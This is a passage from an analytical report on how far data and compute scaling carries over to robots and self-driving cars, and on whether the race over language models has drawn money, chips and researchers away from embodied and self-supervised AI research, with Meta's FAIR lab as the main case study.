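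Skills also carry over between robots. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 learns across different robot bodies, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms, although its training data showed folding only on much smaller, hobby-grade arms, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). The model had used the industrial arms for other jobs, so it combined a known task with a known body. This kind of generalization improved with scale in Kang's experiments with moving shapes.

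The companies made all these measurements themselves, and some of their headline figures are not very informative. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that the robot maker Figure raised its success rate at chores sixfold about a month after it began paying people to film themselves doing housework. A sixfold rise could take a robot from 15% to 90%, or from 2% to 12%.

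### Driving as a second test

Self-driving cars have had longer to improve and far more real-world use. In a 2025 study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Waymo researchers used about 500,000 hours of driving data to train models to predict where cars and pedestrians would go next and to plan a route among them. Error fell as a power law in training compute, as it does for language models. Models trained with more compute also drove better in a simulator where other road users reacted to them. This test matters because a model can predict recorded traffic well and still drive badly.

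The best use of extra compute was to increase model size about 1.5 times as fast as data on a logarithmic scale. With ten times the compute, the model would be about four times as large and train on about 2.5 times as much data. More driving data therefore still helped, even after half a million hours.

Waymo's dataset holds 10,000 times as many hours as the 50 a learner driver spends under supervision, but cars that learn slowly can still become safe. Waymo's researchers compared the cars' crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human crash rates in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The comparison wasn't independent. It also covers only places where Waymo already operates, so it doesn't show how close the cars are to meeting LeCun's standard of being able to drive anywhere.

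Driving is also unusually well suited to cameras and recorded data. A car has few controls and must avoid touching anything but the road, while nearly everything a household robot does involves contact. Success in driving is therefore weak evidence that the same approach will work for household robots.

### Levine's case against substitutes

Sergey Levine, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts that scaling works for robots but doubts that cheaper data can replace recordings of real robots. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, he criticizes three substitutes: simulation, videos of people and recordings from hand-held grippers. He compares them to a spork, which can serve as a spoon or a fork but is worse than either.

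A person has to decide how each substitute corresponds to the robot, as Nvidia's team did when it converted human fingers into robot joints. The substitute helps only where the same behaviour works in both cases and the model treats the two as alike. Levine argues that more capable models are better at telling them apart, so substitutes help in fewer situations as models grow. A developer can hide the difference, for example by removing the human hand from the picture, but that withholds information the model could have used. Levine therefore wants substitutes to supplement robot data, not replace it.

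The RAI Institute notes that simulated physics does not always capture flexible objects or contacts that change quickly, so a robot that practises folding in a simulator may learn how the simulated cloth behaves instead of how real cloth does. Adding some simulated practice to real data can still help a great deal.

Later results with human data are hard to reconcile with the shrinking overlap. GEN-1's base model used no robot data, and larger models gained more from human recordings than smaller ones did. Levine's own company, Physical Intelligence, found something similar, announcing research in December 2025 on how the ability to learn robot tasks from human video emerges as its models scale. One reader of the essay also objected that a human hand is more like a robot hand than a simple gripper is, so data from the wrong robot could be a worse substitute than video of people.

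A weaker version of the argument still holds, because most of these systems needed some recordings from the robot itself before they worked well. Nvidia's team added only four hours of robot data to 50 hours of matching human recordings, and called that stage critical. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence still asked customers to upload data and retrain the model for their own machines (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). But for some tasks, the robot data needed has fallen from hundreds of hours to one or less, which developers can collect.

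Levine expects robots at work to produce the data. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* describes his idea of a flywheel, in which useful robots gather experience that makes them more useful. The robots must first be good enough to put to work, and cheap human recordings may be the quickest way to get them there.

### What cameras miss

Jitendra Malik is concerned that recordings leave out touch and force, which he argues matter as much as vision for skilled hands. A video of someone picking up an egg shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed, and the fingers often hide the point of contact. If force is the missing information, even a million hours of video won't supply it, just as captions consistently leave out which object is to the left of another.

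In *NeuralFeels with Neural Fields*, a 2024 study Malik co-wrote, software tracked an object's position while a robot hand turned it. When something blocked most of the camera's view, adding touch sensors improved tracking by up to 94% over vision alone.

His argument applies to Levine's preferred data too. Potter notes that people who teleoperate robots often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes their movements clumsy. Generalist gives this as one reason its wearable devices produce faster and more natural movements. The wearer can feel the object, so touch shapes the recorded motion even where no sensor measures it. A robot with only cameras may learn to copy that motion, but it won't notice a wet glass starting to slip until the camera shows it moving.

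Nvidia's robot, however, learned to peel one card from a deck and press a syringe plunger without touch sensing, using three cameras and the positions of its own joints. Touch is therefore not necessary for every delicate task, though it might have made these easier to learn.

### Failures that remain

More data has been most effective against unfamiliar rooms and objects, as long as the data are varied. It has done much less for precision. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, had a simulated robot arm put a square peg into a square hole and varied the clearance between them. The number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate followed this formula:

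log₂(demonstrations) = n + m ÷ (clearance − c)

The constant c is the limit that no amount of data can beat, which was 2.35 millimetres for this robot. As the clearance approaches c, the fraction grows without bound, and the number of demonstrations grows much faster still. The fitted constants give:

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | about 430 | about 2,300 |
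| 7 mm | about 710 | about 12,000 |
| 6 mm | about 1,000 | about 39,000 |
| 5 mm | about 1,900 | about 305,000 |
| 4 mm | about 7,300 | about 29 million |

The team trained the robots on hundreds to thousands of demonstrations, so the largest numbers are extrapolations. The robots also learned from scratch in a simulator, and a pretrained model might need fewer demonstrations. Still, a 4-millimetre gap is generous compared with the gaps in factory work or a door lock.

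Scaling up the data therefore fails in the strong sense for this task, because some error, c, remains however much data is added. But Xu and colleagues found that c depends on the whole system, and that a camera on the robot's wrist or a better demonstrator lowered it. They did not try touch sensors, which would be the natural next test of Malik's argument. Changing the equipment can reduce error that more data can't remove, and the developer can then go back to collecting data.

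Robots also do much worse on tasks that their developers did not choose. Xiaomi's model took first place on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, with an average success rate of 13.93%, and the runner-up scored 8.8%. Training on real recordings may have put Xiaomi's model at a disadvantage in simulation, but it scored 74.5% on another simulated benchmark, so that can't fully explain the low score.

Even a 99% success rate is low for housework, because a household repeats the same small tasks so often. A robot that loads 40 dishes into a dishwasher each day and handles each one correctly 99% of the time will make at least one mistake on about one day in three. A mistake might only leave a fork badly placed, and GEN-1 can often recover by setting an object down and trying again, but some mistakes would break a glass.

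## How competition over compute could crowd out other research

Image models, video models and robots all improve with more compute and data, so the researchers who build them need the same chips and many of the same skills as the companies that train language models. Competition from those companies could crowd this research out. Some kinds of competition threaten embodied and self-supervised learning much more than other kinds do.

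### The fear of falling behind

LeCun uses the phrase "trench that everybody is digging" to describe companies that copy each other because leaving the race looks too dangerous. *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* excerpts a New York Times interview in which he calls this a "herd effect" that "does not leave much room for other approaches". According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he said at the VivaTech conference in 2026 that the labs poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk deviating.

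Competition can keep a company's chips on language models even if its managers don't believe these models lead to human-level AI, or consider world models the better long-term investment. Suppose the company moves a fifth of its chips from language models to world models and its rivals do not. Its next language model comes out a few months late, and customers can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon. The company would almost certainly lose business soon, while any gain from world models is uncertain and years away.

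LeCun says something like this happened at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg backed his world-model project but the AI organization turned to catching up on language models in 2025. He now runs a company that sells the alternative, so he has a stake in this account. He also told the New York Times that more creative Chinese companies could reach human-level AI first, so even by his account, not everyone who could pay for a different approach is following the rest of the industry.

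### Chips that suit one kind of method

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Unsuitable hardware held back neural networks for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors then available were bad at doing many simple multiplications at once, which is most of the work in training a network. Graphics processing units (GPUs) were good at it, though engineers had developed them for video games and film animation. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, researchers did the same job with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

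Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, an image model designed to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips, which manufacturers have optimized for the multiplications in standard networks. Researchers testing them can run fewer experiments for the same money and may give up on an idea that only needed a different chip. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods their customers already use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry that chips built for transformers could hold back alternatives such as diffusion models that generate text.

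Hooker concedes that nobody can easily tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. Researchers can also influence what manufacturers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before those chips are common, which helps create a market for them. Companies that design their own chips can follow this advice more easily than universities can.

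The hardware argument applies only weakly to the research LeCun wants to protect. DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 are transformers, and many robot models are built around a language model, so they all run well on the chips that language-model companies buy. Their developers have to worry about the chips' price and supply, but not their design. The hardware lottery is a bigger obstacle to ideas further from the mainstream, such as the brain-like "neuromorphic" chips that Hooker lists among the directions with no immediate commercial use.

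### What a university can afford

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a survey which found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time in 2024, and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. If each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations a second, a good rate for a recent chip, four of them would take more than six years to train GPT-3, a model from 2020. The compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from a university.

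Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured how the balance had shifted over the two decades before. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* gives their figures:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who went to industry | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
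| Largest AI models that came from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks on which industry had the best model, alone or with a university | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Industry's share of papers rose much less than its share of the largest models. Universities still publish most papers, but their models are far smaller. In 2021, industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones.

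Public funding has not closed the gap. Academic demand for GPUs on Canada's national computing platform grew 25-fold after 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of it. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year, but the foundation made about 20% fewer new grants, and applicants' success rate fell from 26% to 19%. Allen and Taufer conclude that more of the money is going to fewer, larger projects. A pilot of a national AI computing resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, and in September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version.

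Whether the shortage harms alternatives to language models is less clear. Ahmed told the Financial Times that many researchers "had abandoned certain research trajectories" because they could not compete with industry, and his example was building large language models (the article is excerpted in beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*). A professor who gives that up may turn to a subject that companies neglect, so the shortage could increase research on such subjects instead of crowding it out.

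A shortage of compute does more damage when the alternative method also needs scale. Image models trained without captions, for example, overtook CLIP only in their largest versions. A university team that could afford only the smaller models would have seen its method lose to CLIP every time, and could reasonably have dropped it.

Compute doesn't guarantee influence, however. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that an institution's citations correlated only modestly with its number of GPUs, and more strongly with its total computing power. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the claim in its title on papers from leading language-processing conferences. Hooker has since argued that the advantage may shift back towards clever algorithms. Her evidence, summarized in Dubach's *The Most Expensive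 Assumption in AI*, includes two models with 8 billion parameters that beat older ones with 176 billion and 180 billion. But Meta and Cohere trained those small models, so their results don't show what a university with four GPUs can do.

### Salaries, benchmarks and reviewers

The share of new AI PhDs hired by companies rose to nearly 70%, compared with 30% to 40% in the life sciences over the same period. Companies also hired eight times as many AI professors a year as they had in 2006. These figures end in 2020, before ChatGPT made AI researchers even more valuable.

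A researcher who joins a company can often keep working on the same subject. Company teams invented the transformer and built DINO and V-JEPA 2, and the same researchers might have achieved less at a university. Hiring crowds out other research when the new employer moves people onto language models or stops them publishing. A professor who leaves also stops training students, which could set back a subject with few professors for years.

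Benchmarks can narrow research even when researchers don't change jobs. A world model that outputs lists of numbers can't be scored on a test that requires written answers. Its developers have to attach another program to it or design their own test, and few readers will know what counts as a good score. Brookings warns that benchmarks influence what researchers try next, so the companies with the top scores increasingly set the field's direction.

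Grants and peer review can have a similar effect. Allen and Taufer write that academics may reasonably study what is fundable instead of what they think matters most when promotion depends on winning grants. They present this as a concern to investigate, not a finding. The sociologists Johan Chu and James Evans argue that scientists face so many papers that they become what Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021) calls "cognitively overloaded". Reviewers then look for how a paper relates to well-established work, which puts papers unrelated to that work at a disadvantage.

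### Why rivals choose the same project

Economists have studied how competition affects both how much research people do and which projects they choose. Suppose two firms can each choose a safe project worth 10 or an unfamiliar one with an expected value of 15. If both choose the safe project, they share its value. A firm that chose the unfamiliar one would capture only a quarter of its value, because rivals would copy what it learned.

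| | Firm A gets | Firm B gets | Total value, including to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose the safe project | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A chooses the safe project, B the unfamiliar one | 10 | 3.75 | 25 |

Either firm would rather get 5 than 3.75, so both choose the safe project and together produce 10 when they could have produced 25. If a firm could capture more than a third of the unfamiliar project's value, one of them would switch to it.

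Crowding is also partly self-limiting. When a third firm joins the safe project, each firm's share falls to 3.33, and trying the unfamiliar project becomes the better choice. But if a firm that leaves also loses customers worth 2, the unfamiliar project is worth only 1.75 to it, and no firm would leave until six were on the safe project with 1.67 each. The fear of falling behind that LeCun describes can keep firms on the safe project in this way long after their shares have become small.

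The example assumes that a second firm adds nothing to the safe project. In practice, rival companies push each other to improve and try different methods. If two firms together raised the safe project's value to 25, society would lose nothing when both chose it.

In the example, the firms make the wrong choice because they can't keep most of what they create. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, show that rivals can crowd together even when inventors keep the full value of their inventions. They imagine two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. One researcher has a 3/8 chance of solving either problem in a given period, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance. If one is already working on the better problem, the second can expect:

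- value added by joining: (1/2 − 3/8) × 3 = 0.375
- value added by taking the other problem: 3/8 × 1 = 0.375
- personal reward for joining: half of 1/2 × 3 = 0.75
- personal reward for taking the other problem: 0.375

Both choices add the same value, but joining doubles the newcomer's expected reward. The extra 0.375 comes from the first researcher, whose expected reward falls from 1.125 to 0.75. If the two can spend a second period on whatever remains unsolved, splitting up at first produces slightly more in total (2.55 against 2.5), but each would still rather join the other on the better problem.

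The loss is tiny in this case, but with many projects of different values, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the best allocation could produce up to about 20% more than competition does. They argue that the losses can be much larger once researchers move on from solved problems to new ones. Patents don't help because they don't give anyone ownership of a problem until it is solved.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, identify two other distortions. Firms race to make easy but less valuable discoveries, and they favour difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value. Prizes and patents may fail to correct this, because the right reward depends on what inventors could have discovered but didn't. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution (2017), such policies may do worse than leaving the market alone. *Crises and the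 Direction of Innovation* (2021) uses a related model and finds that when a crisis raises the available profits and more firms enter, firms shift their effort to quicker, less valuable projects. The same could happen in AI, where the boom has also raised the reward for arriving early.

Sutskever's remark that companies saw scaling as a safer bet than looking for new ideas fits these economic models well, but they don't show that language models get too much research effort. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that if researchers can switch projects freely and never duplicate each other's work, as Bryan and Lemus assume, everyone should work on the most valuable project first and then move to the next. A supporter of scaling could say the industry is doing this. Hopenhayn and Squintani also hold the number of researchers fixed, so anyone who joins one project must leave another, but the number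 of AI researchers has been growing very quickly.

### What researchers publish

If crowding out is happening, it should eventually affect what researchers publish. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of it in 1.84 million papers posted online by August 2020. They picked out the AI papers and used a program to group words from the abstracts into topics, based on which words appeared together. After they discarded generic topics, 557 remained.

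They measured diversity in three ways. One measure considers how evenly papers are spread across topics, another how different the topics are from each other, and the third combines the two:

diversity = the sum, over all pairs of topics, of (share of one × share of the other × distance between them)

If a field has two topics at a distance of 0.8 and each has half the papers, its diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If one topic grows to 90% of the papers, diversity falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072, even if nobody has stopped working on the other.

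Diversity rose strongly after 2012 on the first and third measures, then levelled off from 2017 while the number of papers grew rapidly. Some of the team's checks with other methods found a slight decline, but "narrowing" is too strong a word for the main result.

Papers with a company author were less diverse than the rest on all three measures. The difference was less clear when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organizations and adjusted for how much each published. Only five of their 18 estimates were clearly different from zero, though in all five, companies had narrower research. Some of the organizations with the narrowest research were universities, including MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision and recommendation systems, while academics did relatively more work on health, ethics and self-driving vehicles.

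Robotics' share of topics grew, while the shares of symbolic AI and, to a lesser extent, statistical methods outside deep learning shrank. This supports people who think AI needs more explicit rules and logic when they say that work was losing out, but it doesn't support the same claim about robotics, at least before 2020.

Newer studies suggest that the concentration has continued. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026), which follows 150 topics, says that deep learning's growing dominance may be overshadowing other topics. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compared the words and technical terms in pairs of papers and found that computer science papers have become more alike as the field concentrates on deep learning and generative AI, while the diversity of physics and mathematics papers hardly changed after 2022. Stock phrases can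 distort this measure. Papers in health and the life sciences also seemed to be growing more alike, but much of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed 105 such phrases.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Subtracting the papers with "language model" among their keywords from the total gives the number of papers on everything else:

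| Year | All papers | Language-model papers | Share | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 | under 4% | over 8,390 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 8% | 11,177 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 19% | 16,080 |

The number of language-model papers grew at least elevenfold in three years, but the number of other papers also nearly doubled. Some of those other papers are about language models but don't list the phrase as a keyword, so the true number is lower. Papers on diffusion models rose from about 128 to 2,101. Reinforcement learning kept growing steadily, though large language models overtook it as the most common topic in 2024.

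Khanbayov and Kurban also flagged topics that might surge from 2026 to 2028, including world models. In a test on earlier data, only 27% of the topics their method flagged went on to surge, but that was twice the rate for all topics. None of the five conferences specializes in robotics, so the counts provide little evidence about embodied research.

The rise in language model research extends well beyond AI conferences. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found many papers on language models at 77 computer science conferences from 2019 to 2024. Some other topics shrank for good reason. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), an analysis of more than 100,000 papers, found flat or declining trends for neural machine translation, an older approach to translating text. General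 language models now translate well, so researchers have less reason to work on it.

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans analysed about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 in ten large fields to study whether such fields get stuck. According to ZME Science's *There are more studies than ever but innovation is lagging*, when electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% received about 9% of all citations and the bottom half 44%. At more than 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received almost 17% and the bottom half only 20%. In large fields, the list of most-cited papers also changed less, and new papers were less likely to disrupt earlier work.

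In the supplement to their paper, Chu and Evans acknowledge that a field's age could explain the pattern as well as its size can, since a field may settle on productive ideas as it ages and then grow because of them. Recent AI research only partly fits their theory. AI conferences are more crowded than ever, but diffusion models and language models each went from marginal to central within about three years. AI researchers do take up new ideas, though they tend to take up the same ones at the same time.

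### What scaling gives back

The race over language models also produces tools that other researchers use. Meta created PyTorch, which many academics use to build neural networks, and Klinger and colleagues found signs that company researchers were more likely than others to release their code. Pretrained models help even more, because a university robotics group can download an image encoder that cost far more to train than the group could spend. When this works, spending on scaling can help embodied research more than it harms it.

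Hooker's history also supports this reply. Video games attracted money and engineers that could have gone to neural networks, but the gaming market funded the GPUs that made neural networks practical. Spending on language models may likewise fund the chips used by whatever approach comes after them.

Academic groups can use free models only as long as companies keep releasing them. Meta has released DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 for others to build on, but no law requires it to release the next version, and a group that relies on a company's model can't easily study how different training data would change the results. Free models also speed up research that builds on them, so a student who can adapt an existing model in a week has less reason to spend a year on a design that needs training from scratch.

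### How to test for displacement

Crowding out means that a line of research gets less than it would have without the competition. This can happen even when the total going to that research is rising, and a falling share isn't enough to prove it. Testing for it requires a good estimate of what would have happened without the competition. One way to get that estimate is to compare groups that faced the competition with similar groups that did not.

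Suppose that language-model companies hired staff away from 50 university robotics groups after 2022 but left 50 similar groups alone. These numbers are invented:

| Papers per group each year | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that lost staff | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Groups that did not | 10 | 16 | +6 |

Both sets of groups published more, so a count of robotics papers would make the field look healthy. The comparison suggests that each affected group published four fewer papers a year than it would have otherwise. This estimate holds only if publication in the two sets followed the same trend before 2022, which earlier records could show. Companies also tend to hire from the strongest groups, which might otherwise have grown faster than the rest. In that case, the true loss would be more than four papers a year. To measure the loss to robotics as a whole, the researchers would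 also have to track the people who left and subtract any robotics work they did for their new employers.

Researchers could test more cleanly whether compute shortages hold back other research where a national computing platform scores applications and rejects most of them. They could compare applicants who narrowly succeeded with those who narrowly failed, since the two groups should be nearly alike apart from the compute they received. If the unsuccessful applicants published much less on video prediction or robot learning over the next few years, the shortage was holding that research back. Blaming language models for the shortage would take more, such as evidence that the queue grew mainly because of applications to work on them.

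The effect of private investment on other research is harder to trace. A billion dollars invested in a language-model company takes nothing from robotics if the investor would otherwise have spent it on an office building. The best evidence would be a record of which robotics companies the same investors considered and turned down, but investors seldom publish one.

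## Whether embodied and self-supervised research lost money and people

It is easier to see one kind of research displace another inside a company than across an industry, because the same managers divide a single budget and staff. Meta is the best-documented case. Its Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) lab, which produced DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, had to compete with language-model teams for chips and people.

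### FAIR before and after ChatGPT

Mark Zuckerberg and LeCun founded FAIR in December 2013 to do open research, and it grew to about 1,000 people. A researcher who left in 2021 recalled that anyone could pitch a project in robotics, vision or speech to a manager and start work on it (Goldman, 2025, *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*).

FAIR's troubles began before the race to build language models. In 2022 Meta moved the lab into Reality Labs, its division for virtual and augmented reality, and many researchers left. ChatGPT came out that November. FAIR then made Meta competitive again by building Llama, a language model released in February 2023, but six months later more than half of Llama's 14 authors had left the company. Many of them left after a fight over computing resources with another Meta team that was building a rival model. So the shortage of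 compute also drove away people who worked on language models, the favoured technology.

In January 2024 Meta combined FAIR with GenAI, the group that built its generative AI products. Fortune (2024) reported that Zuckerberg wanted faster progress on consumer products, partly to attract engineers who were choosing OpenAI and well-funded start-ups. The next year, many of the seven former Meta employees Goldman interviewed said that FAIR had been declining for years and got less computing power than the generative AI teams. One said that "more and more people" across the industry were being forced to move into generative AI.

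This is direct testimony of crowding out, but it comes from people who had left and includes no compute figures. Meta refused to confirm or deny the difference. It told Goldman that its commitment to FAIR remained strong, that the two groups worked closely together and that FAIR would continue its long-term research. LeCun, who was still at Meta, called the moment "a new beginning" because a separate product group left FAIR free to concentrate on that research. The next few months partly supported his view. FAIR released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025 and DINOv3 in August, so it still had enough compute to train a model on a million hours of video.

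The balance shifted further in June 2025, when Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, as part of a $14 billion deal. He took charge of TBD Lab, a new team that trains Meta's largest models. In a memo quoted in The Verge's *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Wang described FAIR as "an innovation engine" whose ideas the company would integrate and scale.

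That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs in FAIR and in its AI product and infrastructure teams. It spared TBD Lab, which kept hiring, according to Associated Press' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025). Wang said a smaller team would need "fewer conversations" to make a decision and each person would have more impact, as quoted by Fortune (2025). Meta encouraged affected staff to apply for other jobs at the company. FAIR lost only some of the 600 jobs, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that its losses included some senior directors.

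The clearest loss to embodied research was FAIR's robotics group. LeCun told MIT Technology Review that Meta had eliminated it, which he considered a strategic mistake. Even that loss doesn't show that the money went to language models, since in early 2025 Meta had also set up a team in Reality Labs to develop humanoid robots. Some of the effort may have moved from research to products.

Meta also kept working on vision. It hired Tim Brooks, who had led Google DeepMind's work on simulating the world, to build generative models of several kinds of data, according to Transformer. JEPA, LeCun's preferred method, lost much more ground than visual research as a whole. *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) reports that Meta's new head of AI research, Dawn Song, named "economically valuable" agents as the next frontier in June 2026.

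### LeCun's reasons for leaving

LeCun confirmed on 19 November 2025 that he would leave Meta after 12 years to continue his research at a new company (quoted in Channels Television, 2025). His later explanations only partly support the crowding-out claim.

In a Financial Times interview, summarized in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he blamed the company's direction and internal politics. He said the team behind Llama 4, the language model Meta released in April 2025, had "fudged" its test results "a little bit", and that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. He described the people Meta then hired as "completely LLM-pilled" and said staying became "politically difficult". He also complained that product teams had chosen safe, proven ideas over FAIR's new ones.

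At the RAISE Summit in Paris in 2026, LeCun gave another reason for leaving Meta, one that had little to do with the AI race. He said the first uses of world models would be industrial, such as controlling factories and engines, and The Next Web reports that he thought this a poor fit for a company built to connect people. The split was friendly enough that LeCun said Meta would work with his company, and he later suggested that Meta could be its first customer.

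A lack of money also can't fully explain why learning from video fell behind learning from text. LeCun says in *Learning Abstractions* that he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before transformers succeeded with language, and that video proved "much harder". He ran FAIR, with Meta's funding, for several of those years.

### The new companies

Within months of LeCun's departure, investors were putting very large sums into alternatives to language models:

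| Company | Approach | Amount raised in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | World models that predict encodings | $1.03 billion |
| World Labs | Generated three-dimensional worlds | $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning without human data | over $1 billion |
| Odyssey | World models that generate video | $310 million |

The figure for LeCun's AMI Labs comes from eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* (2026), and the others come from Transformer. World Labs belongs to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known for her work on image recognition. Ineffable belongs to David Silver, who led reinforcement-learning research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026.

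Together the four raised more than $3.3 billion. AMI had no plans to earn revenue when it raised its money, and Ineffable has no product, so investors were funding the kind of long-term research that FAIR's former staff said big companies had stopped supporting. One of those former researchers had told Goldman that the industry was in a phase of "exploitation" and that exploration would "come back very soon", which it did, though mostly at new companies.

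Some researchers also moved from language models to embodied AI. According to Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Louis Castricato had studied language models for more than seven years before he began to feel he was hitting a dead end. He founded Overworld, which develops AI that can understand and navigate a world, but he also left Brown University, so university research lost him too.

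Not all of these sums count as funding for embodied or self-supervised research. Silver's approach relies on learning from experience but doesn't need a robot or a camera, and Odyssey's models generate pixels, which LeCun considers a waste of effort. The labels companies use are also becoming less informative. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March 2026 that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding".

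LeCun's fame clearly helped as well, since an unknown researcher with the same ideas would probably not have raised a billion dollars. Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with symbolic reasoning, raised $13.5 million that month. AMI's round was about 76 times as large.

Robotics companies have raised even more. Figure announced over $1 billion in September 2025, and Skild AI, which develops software to control many kinds of robot, announced about $1.4 billion in January 2026. Any total for the year depends heavily on whether it includes self-driving cars, because Waymo alone raised $16 billion in February. Waymo's majority owner is Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind and trains the Gemini language models. Competition over language models has therefore not stopped an expensive embodied project from growing at Alphabet.

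### Why totals and shares give different answers

The companies that scale language models have raised far more. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in its November 2026 offering, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). That comes to about $81 billion, which is 79 times AMI's round and about four times the total that AMI, World Labs, Ineffable, Odyssey, Skild and Waymo raised in 2026.

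The companies' valuations make a better comparison than the sums they raised, because an established company's share offering differs from a start-up's first round. The offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*. AMI's valuation was $3.5 billion, World Labs' a reported $5 billion and Odyssey's $1.45 billion. Investors therefore valued Anthropic at about 150 times the three world-model companies combined. Much of that difference reflects Anthropic's existing customers, so it doesn't measure how much investors believe in each line of research.

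Spending plans show a similar gap. Meta plans to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years on developing superintelligence, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of AMI's funding round about every two days.

A field can receive much more money while its share of total funding falls. Suppose investors put $10 billion into AI in one year, including $1 billion for robotics, and $100 billion three years later, including $4 billion for robotics. Robotics funding would have quadrupled, but its share would have fallen from 10% to 4%.

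If a project needs a fixed number of chips at a steady price, only the total funding matters, but the share matters when everyone bids for the same scarce people. As a made-up example, if the cost of an experienced researcher rose from $1 million to $5 million over those three years, $4 billion would hire 800 researchers, while $1 billion had once hired 1,000. Companies do compete for researchers on pay. Meta reportedly offered up to $100 million to attract top researchers from its rivals, and AMI's entire round would cover only ten offers of that size.

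Even so, AMI's billion dollars could buy about 25,000 Nvidia H200 chips at $40,000 each, the price Goldman gives, if it spent nothing on salaries or electricity. At the same rate per chip, they could train GPT-3 in under nine hours, compared with more than six years for a typical academic's four chips. World models need far more compute to train than language models do, according to Goldman, so AMI may still run short, though not as severely as a university does.

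The success of language models probably also increased funding for rival approaches. Investors seem unlikely to have valued a company with no products or planned revenue at $3.5 billion in 2019, before ChatGPT showed how quickly AI research could become a large business. If that is right, the race drew people and chips away from world models but also brought money into them.

### Public money in three regions

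Public research in the United States has also had funding problems that companies did not cause. The National Science Foundation's National Robotics Initiative, a grant programme that began in 2011, ended in 2022, before the chatbot race started. Across all fields combined, the foundation's new grants fell by 20% in the 2025 fiscal year. The White House then proposed cutting the foundation's 2026 budget by more than half while protecting AI, but Congress rejected most of the cut. A robotics laboratory that lost a grant in those years may have lost it because of budget politics rather than language models.

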